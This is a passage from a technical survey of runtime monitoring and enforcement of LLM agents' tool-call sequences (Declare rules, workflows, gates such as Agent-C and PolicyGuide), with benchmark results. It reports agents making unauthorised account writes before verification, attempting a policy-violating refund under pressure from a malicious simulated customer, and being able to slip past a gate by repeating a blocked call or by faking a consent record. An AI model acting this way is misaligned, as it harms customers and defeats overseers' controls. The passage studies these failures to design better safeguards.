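| verify, refund, lookup, notify | the agent pays before it has seen the order |
| verify, refund, notify, lookup | the agent looks at the order when everything is over |

The extra freedom is of little use here. In the second sequence, the agent repeats the mistake of the agent that disclosed the camera order, and in the last two it pays out money on an order it has not checked.

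When actions may repeat, R1 to R3 permit not only the double refund but also three refunds before one notification, or thirty. Among permitted traces with a refund, the share containing more than one rises from one in twelve at a length of four calls to 39 per cent (5,923 out of 15,144) at a length of eight. These shares indicate how much the organisation is relying on the agent's judgement. They are not error rates, because an agent doesn't choose traces at random.

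Three more rules can close these gaps. At most one(refund) prevents repeated payments, while precedence(verify, lookup) and precedence(lookup, refund) place the lookup after verification and before the refund. The four actions can then follow only the workflow's sequence. The agent can still escalate at any point, look up the order twice, or stop before paying, all of which the workflow forbids.

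The hard part is noticing gaps in the rules. The joint automaton can help, because a program can follow its arrows and print short permitted traces for someone to review. A reviewer who sees a trace with three refunds in a row will probably object, even if the rules looked complete.

### Fixed fragments among free rules

An organisation can also combine the two forms. The original Declare system already let modellers nest drawn workflows and declarative models inside each other, so that each part of a process followed one style. Alman, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames*, propose applying drawn fragments and constraints to the same run at the same time. (ABPMS stands for AI-augmented business process management system.)

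In this proposal, each fragment has its own list of actions. To check a trace against a fragment, a program deletes from the trace every action not on the list and tests whether the remainder is a complete path through the fragment. A trace is permitted if it passes this test for every fragment and satisfies every constraint. Like a constraint, a drawn fragment therefore restricts only the actions on its list.

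Under this reading, the refund workflow permits *verify, lookup, escalate, refund, notify*, because *escalate* is not on its list. The agent may add steps to a fragment but must finish it once started. The workflow therefore still forbids *verify, lookup, escalate*, the sensible escalation from the first example, because without *escalate* the sequence stops halfway.

A smaller fragment that covers only *refund* and *notify* works better. It permits three paths: neither action, a notification alone, or one refund followed by one notification. These are exactly the paths that R2, R3 and the missing limit on refunds permit together, and R1 can stay a rule. Such fragments, which Alman and colleagues call "pockets of rigidity", suit parts of the work where only a few paths are acceptable, while constraints cover the rest.

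Mixing workflows with constraints does not remove hidden dependencies. Alman and colleagues give an example in which one workflow fragment leads from A to B, another leads from K to L, and each can run at most once. A response rule requires a K after every B. A run that starts with K can never include A, because A leads to B, B requires a later K, and the only K has already happened. They suggest adding a redundant fragment that shows the relation between B and K explicitly.

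Alman and colleagues also examined how well Declare captures common drawn patterns. They tested sequences, parallel branches, exclusive choices and inclusive choices (where one or more branches may run), each in four variants according to whether the pattern was optional and whether it could repeat. For each variant they generated traces from a drawn net, mined Declare constraints from the traces, and checked whether the constraints reproduced the net's behaviour. The constraints did so for 14 of the 16 variants, in some cases only with two additional templates that each relate three actions. They failed for the two inclusive choice variants that could repeat.

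Loops are difficult because a Declare constraint applies to the whole trace. If an agent works through several orders, `not co-existence(refund, escalate)` stops it from refunding one order and escalating another. Binding the rule to the order number would help too, but Alman and colleagues use only action names. They also did not test their proposal on an agent.

### Requirements that no single trace can violate

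All the specifications so far apply to one trace at a time. Some requirements do not fit this scheme, including those about what the agent could have done. One example is "The agent may always hand the case to a person." A trace without an escalation does not violate this requirement, since the agent may not have needed one. De Giacomo and Vardi note that linear-time logics cannot express that an action is possible whenever its preconditions hold, because their formulas cover only what happens in a run. A program can instead check the requirement on the specification itself, by testing whether *escalate* is available in every state from which the run can still end properly. R1 to R3 pass this test, and the refund workflow fails it.

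Other requirements compare several runs. Suppose two customers with the same purchase and the same complaint must get the same decision, whatever their names. If Anne gets a refund and Bob does not, the two traces together violate the requirement, although each is acceptable alone because the shop may grant or refuse a refund. A rule that judges each trace separately has to accept both, so it cannot express the requirement. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. Many secrecy requirements are also hyperproperties, because checking whether an agent's messages depend on data it should keep secret requires comparing runs in which that data differs.

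An organisation can test for equal treatment by running the agent on pairs of cases that differ only in the customer's name. It needs to repeat each pair many times, because a language model's answers can vary even between identical runs. Limits on totals, such as monthly refunds, are easier to check. The organisation can merge the runs into one log and check it as a single long trace.

### Agents without a shared clock

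A single trace also assumes a single order of events. When several agents work at once and exchange messages, none of them sees such an order. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from software development. One agent tests a proposed change to a program, another scans it for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The required tests pass, and the committer receives the result. A further test then fails, but the message about the failure is still in transit when the committer decides. A monitor with a central log sorted by sending time would block the merge, but the committer has received nothing that mentions the failure.

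Causal Past Logic (CPL) expresses rules in terms of what the deciding agent can know. An event is visible to an agent if it happened at that agent or if a chain of messages leads from it to the agent. The formula @B(φ) means that φ is true at the latest visible event of agent B. The committer's condition on the tests is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

where S means "since". At some point the status was "passed", and from then on it has been neither "failed" nor "pending", as far as the committer can see. A further condition requires the test result to concern the same version as the merge proposal, so that an old pass cannot justify a changed program. The security scan has to meet matching conditions.

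In the example, these conditions hold and the merge goes ahead. CPL gives the committer a rule it can evaluate, but does not prevent the bad merge. To prevent it, the organisation would have to change the procedure, for instance by making the committer wait until the test agent confirms that all tests have finished.

To evaluate such conditions, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts the events it knows about from each agent. It attaches the clock to each message, along with the latest truth values it knows for the relevant formulas. Bollig proved, using the proof checker Lean, that the value an agent computes always matches the logic's definition. The clock's counters have no upper limit, so this monitor is not a finite automaton, but in practice the length of a run bounds them.

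The overhead is small compared with that of calling a language model. In Bollig's measurements, the code-review condition took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate scaling test, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

Bollig also asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write two workflows with CPL conditions from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the expected results. In one attempt, Codex first placed the "since" outside the @ operator, so the condition applied to the wrong agent's history. It found and corrected the mistake when it ran its own tests.

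## Workflows as limits on agents

To make an agent follow a workflow, an organisation wraps the model in a program that tracks the current phase. In each phase, the program gives the model an instruction and a few tools, and the model writes the messages and fills in the tools' arguments. For the refund agent, the program might offer only *verify* at first. Once the check succeeds, the program moves to the next phase and replaces *verify* with *lookup*. The model can't pay a refund before the check because it doesn't have the refund tool yet.

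A phase can cover much more than one call. *StateM* (2026) describes a system in which a configuration file lists broad phases of work. The model works freely within a phase, but the run must pass a set of checks before moving to the next. The system scored 95.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

### The case for control flow in code

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that an agent's work mixes two kinds of step. Loops, branches and sequences have to run exactly as specified, which ordinary code does reliably, while summarising a text or judging a result needs a language model. A model samples all its output from a probability distribution, including any decision about what to do next. In their example, an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A three-line loop visits all eight, but a model that runs the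 loop itself may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If a model picked the right next step 99 per cent of the time, independently of earlier steps, it would complete 50 steps without a mistake in only about 61 per cent of runs. This overstates the problem somewhat, since agents can notice and repair some mistakes. A better model would make fewer errors, but it still could not guarantee that the agent follows the correct sequence.

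Qi and colleagues make the same objection to rules in prompts. They say that as the list of rules grows, agents stop following procedural rules, such as running a code checker before every commit, sooner than rules about naming. To follow a procedural rule, the model has to keep track of which step the run has reached.

Qi and colleagues draw their evidence from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer's graphical interface. On tasks that involve several applications, their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded 80 per cent of the time within 15 steps. The same model running its own loop succeeded 60 per cent of the time with up to 100 steps. The comparison does not isolate the effect of control flow, because the baseline scores come from a public leaderboard and the two systems differ in other ways. Qi and colleagues also limit their claim to tasks with a known structure and concede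 that open-ended research may suit an agent that directs itself.

Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, isolated the effect of control. They had three models translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. With the same models, prompts and tools, they varied whether fixed code or the model decided which tool to run next, when to retry and when to stop. The translated programs gave the right output on 96 to 97 per cent of test inputs either way. The clearest advantage of fixed control was that it cut the tokens used per successful translation by a factor of up to 3.5. Its worst runs were also slightly better. But with every model, model control more often produced a program that passed all its tests, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed control does not reduce translation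 quality, which is true of average accuracy but not of this stricter measure.

In regulated industries, the argument for workflows is more legal than statistical. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) starts from quality management in drug manufacturing, where a violation is a regulatory finding even if a monitor catches it. When a contaminated raw material arrives, staff must rate the severity, contain the problem, find its cause, get corrective actions approved and close the case, and whoever investigates may not also approve. The companies already maintain formal models of these processes. The paper proposes "compliance-by-construction", in which the process model determines which activities are available at each point and the language model only carries them out.

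For the severity rating, a program would give the model the incident description and the relevant procedures, and accept only "minor", "major" or "critical" as an answer. It would also check that a critical rating triggers a notice to the regulator. If the output failed a check, the program would return the violated condition to the model and prompt it again. Otherwise it would move on to the next step.

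This design rules out skipped approvals and steps in the wrong order. It doesn't stop the model from rating a critical incident as minor, in the right format and at the right moment. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge this and would keep separate guardrails for errors of judgement. They also say that the approach as a whole has yet to be shown feasible. Guardrails can also prevent violations, by checking a call before it runs, and they don't need a process model to do so. Rombach and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they describe guardrails as catching violations only after the fact.

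### A state machine on banking tasks

The most direct test of such a workflow on a customer-service agent went badly for the workflow. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, used 97 simulated banking tasks from a benchmark called τ-Knowledge. A task takes nine or ten tool calls on average and draws on about 19 of the bank's 698 documents. It counts as solved only if the agent makes all the required calls and leaves the bank's database in exactly the right state. They compared three agents:

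- a baseline, which has the bank's policy and all the tools but no further structure
- a skill-file agent, which is the baseline plus three prose documents on banking procedures, conversation and searching
- a state machine, in which code moves the agent through greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation, with separate instructions and tools for each phase.

Lim and colleagues call the skill-file agent "declarative", meaning that it reads instructions in prose, which the model may not follow and no program checks. None of the three agents has a declarative model in Declare's sense.

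Besides tracking the phase, the state machine queued the customer's requests and sorted them. For example, the bank doesn't raise a credit limit while a dispute is pending, so if a customer wanted to file a dispute and get a higher limit, the code put the limit increase first. It also capped retries and prompted the model again when the model wrote text instead of making the tool call the phase required.

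Lim and colleagues ran all three agents on five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Qwen3.5-Flash. They used two retrieval settings, one where the prompt contained the documents needed for the task and one where the agent had to search for them. This gave 30 conditions, with one run per task in each. The tasks were the same in every condition, so Lim and colleagues could compare agents task by task. In the table, a win is a task that the agent solved and the baseline did not, and a loss is the reverse.

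| Agent | Documents in the prompt | Agent searches | Both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill files | 36 wins, 49 losses | 37 wins, 22 losses | 73 wins, 71 losses |
| State machine | 22 wins, 95 losses | 24 wins, 37 losses | 46 wins, 132 losses |

The skill files made no difference overall. They did relatively better when the agent had to search (p = 0.016 for the difference between the settings), but their advantage in that setting could still be due to chance (p = 0.067). Lim and colleagues infer that such instructions help mainly by supplying information the agent failed to find.

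With the documents in the prompt, the state machine significantly lowered success on four of the five models, all except Qwen3.5-Flash. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the success rate fell from 46 to 20 per cent. Some of the harm shows in the account-changing calls, where the share with correct arguments fell in nine of the ten combinations of model and setting. In the worst case, with Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 51.5 to 16.7 per cent. The skill files raised this share in all ten combinations.

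These results come from one hand-built state machine with several mechanisms running at once. They don't show which mechanism caused the harm or whether a better workflow would also have failed.

### A check on the phase and a check on the tool

The bank requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before changing anything, and the state machine was supposed to guarantee this. Whenever the agent was in the execution phase, the code checked whether verification had succeeded and, if not, sent the agent back. Even so, the state-machine agent made unauthorised writes, meaning account changes before a successful verification, in all ten combinations of model and setting. They affected 1 to 13.5 per cent of tasks.

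The check failed because it controlled the agent's phase but not its individual tool calls. The code used rules of thumb to determine the phase, and these could be wrong. If the code placed the agent in the advisory or confirmation phase and the model then called a write tool, nothing compared that call with the record of verification.

The state machine brought no significant improvement where the baseline already followed the rule, and in one case, DeepSeek-v4-Flash with search, it introduced unauthorised writes in six tasks. It did help Claude Haiku 4.5 when the documents were in the prompt, reducing the share of tasks in which the model broke the rule from 41.7 per cent without support to 11.7 per cent. But the prose skill files reduced it to 15.6 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the state machine's result.

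Violation rates also depend on which model simulates the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised writes in 32 per cent of tasks when GPT-4o-mini simulated the customer, but in 10 per cent when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. Lim and colleagues therefore used the same simulated customer in all their main comparisons.

They then dropped the state machine and put the condition on the tools. The new agent was the baseline plus a program that intercepted any write call made before a successful verification and returned an instruction to verify first. They ran it on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the documents in the prompt, and none of its 467 write calls came before verification. It solved 49 per cent of the tasks, compared with 46 per cent for the baseline (a difference within the noise) and 20 per cent for the state machine. The cost per task rose from 0.9 to 2.2 cents because some conversations became longer.

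This rule is R1 in a bank: precedence(verify, write), with the added condition that the verification succeeded. The check on the tools, not the agent labelled "declarative", therefore corresponds to a Declare constraint. Zero violations is expected if every write has to pass the check, so the more informative result is that task success did not fall. But Lim and colleagues showed this for only one model, whose baseline broke the rule in just 4.3 per cent of tasks. The check would block Claude Haiku 4.5 far more often, and they did not test how well it recovers.

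Another experiment suggests that state held in code can help a great deal if it acts on individual steps. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents procurement plans whose steps had prerequisites. The agents were to carry out each step once, unless the user explicitly ordered a repeat. In Declare terms, the prerequisites are precedence constraints and the limit on repeats is a version of "at most one". A program recorded which steps were complete, accepting only a receipt from actual execution as proof.

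Zhang and colleagues varied how strongly this record influenced the agent. With only the conversation to go on, the model Qwen3-235B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, completed 38 per cent of plans without error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55 per cent, and a direct instruction at each turn raised it to 84 per cent. When a gate also refused steps that broke the rules, the figure was 98 per cent. In one run, when the user merely mentioned a finished step, the agent with the checklist remarked that the step was already marked as done and then repeated it.

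The 98 per cent is little evidence of the agent's ability, because a trivial policy that attempts every requested step would score 99 per cent behind the same gate. When the model reasoned before each turn, the direct instructions worked about as well as the gate. On PM-Bench, a benchmark where the agent must recognise from free text when to act, the gate relied on a language model to interpret the text. Enforcing that model's mistakes made a smaller agent score lower than it did with the conversation alone.

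### Guiding an agent along a policy graph

A workflow can guide an agent through a long procedure, whereas a gate can only refuse wrong calls. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses GPT 5.4 to turn a company's written policy into a graph whose nodes are steps such as identifying the customer, running a diagnostic or obtaining consent. Kang and colleagues checked the graphs by hand. During a conversation, a second language model, the verifier, tracks the agent's position in the graph. Before each reply to the customer, the verifier moves forward from the last recorded node to the first one whose condition the conversation does not yet meet, and tells the agent to do that step. A customer's factual claim counts only if a tool result confirms it. Ordinary code stores the position between turns.

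Kang and colleagues tested the system on three customer-service domains of the benchmark τ²-bench, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. They ran each task four times and counted those the agent solved every time. They also compared the system with their earlier one, PolicyGuard, which checks only calls that change an account.

| Domain | Policy requirements that depend on order | No guide | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
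|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 5% | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 4% | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 54% | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The average rose from 42 per cent without a guide to 62 per cent with PolicyGuide, mostly because of telecom. The retail gain is not statistically significant, and neither is the airline gain over PolicyGuard.

Telecom differs because much of the work happens on the customer's phone. For example, the agent asks the customer to switch off airplane mode, waits, and then checks whether service has returned. A procedure like this may contain no account-changing call, in which case PolicyGuard cannot intervene. Kang and colleagues prove more generally that even a perfect checker can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the checker runs before every action at which the agent might first go wrong.

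With the graph in its prompt but no verifier, the agent had a success rate of 33 per cent on 40 telecom tasks, compared with 68 per cent for the full system. On 40 retail tasks, the same setup reached 35 per cent, below the 58 per cent that the agent reached with no graph. With a verifier that used the policy text instead of the graph, the success rate on telecom was 35 per cent.

To check whether the agent had also followed the procedure, two of the researchers independently wrote down the required order of steps for the telecom tasks and then reconciled their versions. With PolicyGuide, 56 per cent of runs both solved the task and met every requirement, compared with 17.5 per cent without it. More than a third of the PolicyGuide runs that solved the task still missed at least one requirement.

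PolicyGuide is also not a strict limit. After each customer message, it blocks only the first account change that the graph doesn't yet allow, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call gets through. The verifier costs 34 to 56 cents per conversation, and conversations with it take more than five times as long.

### Checking the workflow before use

A program that enforces a workflow also enforces any mistakes in the workflow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks for such mistakes before the agent runs. The tool reads the workflow graph from code written for four common agent frameworks. It then checks the graph for violations of temporal rules and for structural faults, such as a step with no exit or an end point that no path reaches.

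The tool turns each temporal rule into an automaton and searches the graph and the automaton together, recording the current box and the automaton's state at every step. In the refund workflow, the only path passes through *verify* first, so the automaton for R1 never reaches its trap. If a developer adds a shortcut from the start to *lookup* for returning customers, the search finds the path *lookup, refund*, which ends in the trap, and reports it as a counterexample. The number of combinations is at most the number of boxes times the number of automaton states, so the search is fast.

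Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 small workflows they wrote themselves, some with deliberate mistakes. It found structural defects in five, including two with dead ends and one in which agents brainstormed in a loop with no way to finish. It also flagged ten workflows for having no human approval step. They counted one of these flags as a false alarm. Their reported precision of 75 per cent implies that only three were clearly correct and the other six were arguable. These results show that the tool finds known kinds of mistake, but not how common such mistakes are in real workflows.

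Xavier and colleagues also wrote 15 temporal rules and compared the search with 180 randomly generated runs. For two common rule types, the search found every violation that the random runs had found, plus one they had missed, an email draft that no human reviewed. However, the search treats every arrow as usable, even where the conditions on two branches exclude each other. This can cause false alarms, and the researchers did not measure how often.

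The rule language also has gaps. "a, then eventually b" is written as `a -> F b`, but the automaton registers a violation only if *a* happens a second time before *b*. If R2 were written this way, an agent could make one refund, never notify the customer and still pass. The language also cannot directly express a precedence constraint such as R1, although a separate check can require a human step before sensitive tools are used. One example rule, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, is meant to make deployments require approval, but it places the approval after the deployment.

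Checking the graph in advance is useful only if the graph excludes some sequences of tool calls. An agent that chooses freely among all its tools in a single loop can call them in any order, so the search could show only that a violation of R1 is possible.

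## Blocking tool calls that break a constraint

When an agent chooses freely among its tools, a gate has to check each call as the agent makes it.

### One call at the gate

Suppose the refund agent has looked up order 17 but has not verified the customer. Its next call goes through four steps:

1. The model proposes a call, such as a refund of 40 euros on order 17.
2. The gate appends the call to the prefix, which becomes *lookup, refund*. No money has moved yet.
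3. The gate checks the rules against the longer prefix. R1 fails permanently, because no later action can put a verification before this refund.
4. The gate refuses the call, removes it from the prefix and sends the model a reason, such as "verify the customer first". Had the check succeeded, the gate would have executed the call and recorded the result.

The model receives the reason for the refusal in place of a tool result, so it can verify the customer and try again. *MENTOR* describes a gate of the same name that returns a prerequisite call or repaired arguments when it refuses a call.

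Some gates act earlier, while the model is still writing the call. A gate with access to the probabilities of the model's tokens (words or parts of words) can delete a bad call and have the model generate another. MENTOR can also mask the tokens of unsafe calls so that the model never writes them.

The check that blocks tool calls has to be separate from the model. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for packaged agent tools, assumes that neither the agent nor the text it reads will reliably follow a specification.

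### Searching for a permitted continuation

Kamath and colleagues built a gate called Agent-C, whose rule language centres on two predicates, *Before* and *After*. R1 is `Before(refund, True, verify, True)`, which requires a verification before any refund. The names are in the reverse order of those in Declare's precedence(verify, refund). R2 is `After(refund, True, notify, True)`. Each `True` fills a slot that can hold a condition on arguments, earlier results or the current contents of the database.

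The shop's identity rule uses these slots. Before the agent fetches an order, it must have successfully looked up a customer by email, and that customer must own the order. The trace might not contain the owner's name, so the gate reads it from the database through small functions that the tool's developers supply.

Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic by making positions in the trace explicit. If T(t) is the tool called at position t, R1 becomes

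∀t (T(t) = refund → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ T(t′) = verify))

R2 has the same form, with *notify* in place of *verify* and t′ > t. R3 forbids notifications at two different positions. Agent-C can express this by negating a third predicate, *Seq*. The language has no "next" operator, so it cannot express chain response.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C writes the prefix, including that call, as a list of facts. It adds the formulas for all the rules and a requirement that the trace eventually end, then passes everything to an SMT solver. The positions after the prefix are unknowns. If the solver can fill them in so that every formula is true, a permitted continuation exists and the call goes ahead. The gate blocks the call if the solver finds no solution or runs out of time.

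If the agent proposes a second refund after *verify, refund, notify*, the solver finds no solution because of the hidden dependency between R2 and R3, so Agent-C blocks the refund before the money goes out. In effect, Agent-C checks whether a call would make the joint verdict a permanent violation.

Agent-C's response to a failed check depends on whether it can access the model's token probabilities. With an open-weight model it can, so it follows the call as the model writes it, first the tool's name and then each argument. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes only that argument. If the finished call fails the solver's test, Agent-C deletes back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty on the choice that failed. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the model's context. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities, so with their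 models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts again.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Both achieved 100 per cent conformance. Deleting part of a call used 40 to 54 per cent fewer output tokens than prompting again. With deletion, the agent solved 42 per cent of the retail tasks and 39 per cent of the airline tasks, compared with 37 per cent of each when it was prompted again.

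Agent-C also runs the solver when the model stops calling tools and gives its final answer. If a notification is still due at that point, the run ends with an error. Kamath and colleagues' proof of compliance covers only runs that end without an error. A gate of this kind can detect a missing notification but does not send it.

### Agent-C against two other gates

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules made up of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One rule, triggered by a money transfer, asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the user's family. Other enforcements stop the run, carry out a preset action or have the model re-examine its plan. AgentSpec has no temporal operators, but each check is a Python function that receives the run so far, so a developer can hand-code a condition on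 the history. AgentSpec and AgentLTL check each rule separately, whereas Agent-C checks all the rules together.

In their own tests, Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for an agent that executes code and gave the agent 750 risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers, acting as the user, let 58 of them run because they were harmless. On household tasks for a robot, AgentSpec blocked every hazardous instruction, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

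DynaGuard, the language model that checks an agent's output against written policies, also explains the violations it finds so that the agent can revise its answer. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that this feedback improved a small model's score on IFEval, a test of following written instructions. IFEval does not test the separate skill of keeping track of which calls an agent has already made.

The main comparison used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues wrote the same shop policies as rules for Agent-C and AgentSpec, and gave DynaGuard the policy document. The first figure in the table is conformance, the percentage of runs that broke no policy. The second is task success, the percentage of runs that broke no policy and also completed the task. Kamath and colleagues did not run AgentSpec or DynaGuard on the commercial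 models.

| Domain and model | No gate | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 38 / 26 | 77 / 10 | 84 / 37 | 100 / 53 |
| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 31 / 17 | 80 / 8 | 85 / 32 | 100 / 53 |
| Retail, Qwen3-8B | 23 / 11 | 69 / 7 | 86 / 29 | 100 / 42 |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 / 77 | – | – | 100 / 80 |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 92 / 71 | – | – | 100 / 74 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35 / 17 | 69 / 17 | 79 / 39 | 100 / 36 |
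| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 31 / 15 | 75 / 24 | 73 / 34 | 100 / 35 |
| Airline, Qwen3-8B | 35 / 12 | 66 / 17 | 65 / 27 | 100 / 39 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 / 42 | – | – | 100 / 44 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71 / 38 | – | – | 100 / 43 |

Agent-C had the highest task success in every row except one, where AgentSpec was slightly ahead. DynaGuard raised conformance but cut retail success to 10 per cent or less, which suggests that it also blocked many legitimate calls.

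The gains on the commercial models are small. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Kamath and colleagues report average success of 69.3 per cent with Agent-C and 66.1 per cent without it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 64.3 and 61.0 per cent for GPT-5. Part of the gain may come from the definition of success, since a run that solves the task but breaks a policy counts as a failure. The figures support the claim that the gate does not lower these models' success rates, but they don't show that it makes the models better at the tasks.

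The gate made more difference when the simulated customer was malicious. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 such cases for each domain. In one, the customer wants a refund for a credit-card purchase sent to a PayPal account and threatens to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted this refund even though its prompt contained the policy against it. It completed the harmful task in 29 per cent of the retail cases without a gate, while no model completed any with Agent-C.

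### Conformance to the rules as written

The 100 per cent figures mean that the agents conformed to the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them, which can differ from what the shop intended. For example, the shop allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the rule printed in the paper accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the card belongs to the customer. The printed identity rule is stricter than the shop's policy, because it accepts only a lookup by email, while the policy also allows a name and postcode.

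A gate also depends on an accurate trace. Some policies require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool, *action_confirmed*, that only records the consent. If the agent calls it without asking the customer, the trace still contains a confirmation and the rule is satisfied. Agent-C cannot determine from the tool calls it checks whether the customer agreed.

### What a check costs in time

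The checks can be fast. In AgentSpec, evaluating a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. On the customer-service tasks, however, the agent with Qwen3-32B took 333 seconds per task without a gate, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. A few milliseconds per check cannot explain the 76 seconds that AgentSpec added, most of which probably went into what the agent did after a refusal, such as making the missing calls or trying a different one. DynaGuard also needed about 14 gigabytes more graphics memory than the agent alone, because it is a second language model.

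### Scoring a trace

A gate gives a yes or no for each call. For comparing models or training them, a graded measure is more useful, and AgentLTL, the language by Elkoussy and Perez, provides one. Each constraint κᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the compliance score of a trace τ is

C(τ) = 1 − (Σ wᵢ over the violated constraints) / (Σ wᵢ over all constraints)

Suppose R1, R2 and R3 each have weight 3, and a fourth rule, that the refund must be for the right amount, has weight 1. A run that gets only the amount wrong scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and one that only skips the identity check scores 0.7. The weights are a judgement about what matters, so the average score can be high despite a serious breach.

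Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve templates, each a common pattern in agents' work. In one, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends each even number to one tool and each odd number to another, and adds up the results. Others involve loops, nested loops or a search that expands step by step. The correct runs contain 2 to 50 calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like *tool_a*, so a model cannot guess the procedure from them.

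A program executes each task correctly and derives the constraints from that run. They cover six things, with these weights:

- the order of the whole sequence (4)
- the order of pairs of calls (3)
- the number of calls to each tool (3)
- the choice of branch (2)
- arguments that appear in the task text (1.5)
- exact arguments, including computed ones (1)

Exact arguments have a low weight because one early arithmetic error would otherwise spoil every later check. Together, the constraints leave the agent hardly any freedom, so although they are temporal in form, they describe something close to a workflow.

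### Warning or terminating

The experiment had three settings. In *offline scoring*, the agent runs to the end without interference and a program scores the trace afterwards. In *block-and-warn*, a gate blocks a violating call and returns a warning, but if the model's next call is identical, the gate treats it as a deliberate override and executes it. In *soft-block*, there is no override, and the run ends after three violations of the same constraint. Each model had 360 runs per setting. The table gives the average compliance score and the percentage of correct answers.

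| Model | Offline scoring | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62, 33% | 0.72, 30% | 0.62, 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79, 51% | 0.96, 91% | 0.88, 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87, 43% | 0.83, 40% | 0.80, 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60, 56% | 0.87, 79% | 0.53, 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91, 99% | 0.90, 84% | 0.94, 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74, 94% | 0.82, 71% | 0.74, 64% |
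| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83, 83% | 0.89, 77% | 0.72, 60% |

Without interference, the models mostly chose the right tools and arguments but called the tools in the wrong order. The check on the whole sequence had the lowest pass rate for every model, from 11 to 69 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed it only 15 per cent of the time but still gave the right answer in 94 per cent of runs. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of these violations to shortcuts, such as sending several calls at once when the procedure requires one after another. This is harmless with arithmetic tools, but it would do harm if an agent issued a refund at the same time as the identity check that should come before it.

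Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Accuracy rose for only two in Elkoussy and Perez's figures, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although they write that block-and-warn improves accuracy for most models. Those two gains raised the average from 65 to 67 per cent, even though the other five models became less accurate. The researchers say they have no principled account of when enforcement helps.

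Soft-block lowered accuracy for all seven models, to 52 per cent on average. It was the worst setting for five of them on accuracy and for three on compliance. Forced termination hurts because an agent that makes the same mistake three times gets no chance to recover, and the constraints that require later steps fail as well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did far better than its baseline when the gate only issued warnings, and far worse when the gate could end the run.

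Models repeated a refused call exactly after only about 4 per cent of warnings about arguments and 1 per cent of warnings about sequence. But a slightly different call can break the same rule, and the gate then blocks that call too. The gate recorded about 135,000 violations in the block-and-warn setting, about 96,000 of them from one model, Gemma-4-26B. That model made about ten more calls per run than it did without the gate, and its accuracy fell slightly.

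Termination has another drawback that this benchmark could not measure, because its tools change nothing in the world. Elkoussy and Perez warn that halting in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Suppose the refund agent has paid a customer and then tries three times to pay again. Soft-block ends the run before the customer is notified, so the gate itself causes a breach of R2. The run stops in Owing, a non-accepting state of the joint automaton. A gate could check for this before halting and hand the case to a person instead. Whether to block, warn, undo earlier steps or escalate depends on the task, and AgentLTL's two settings cover only some of these options.

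### Correct answers without evidence

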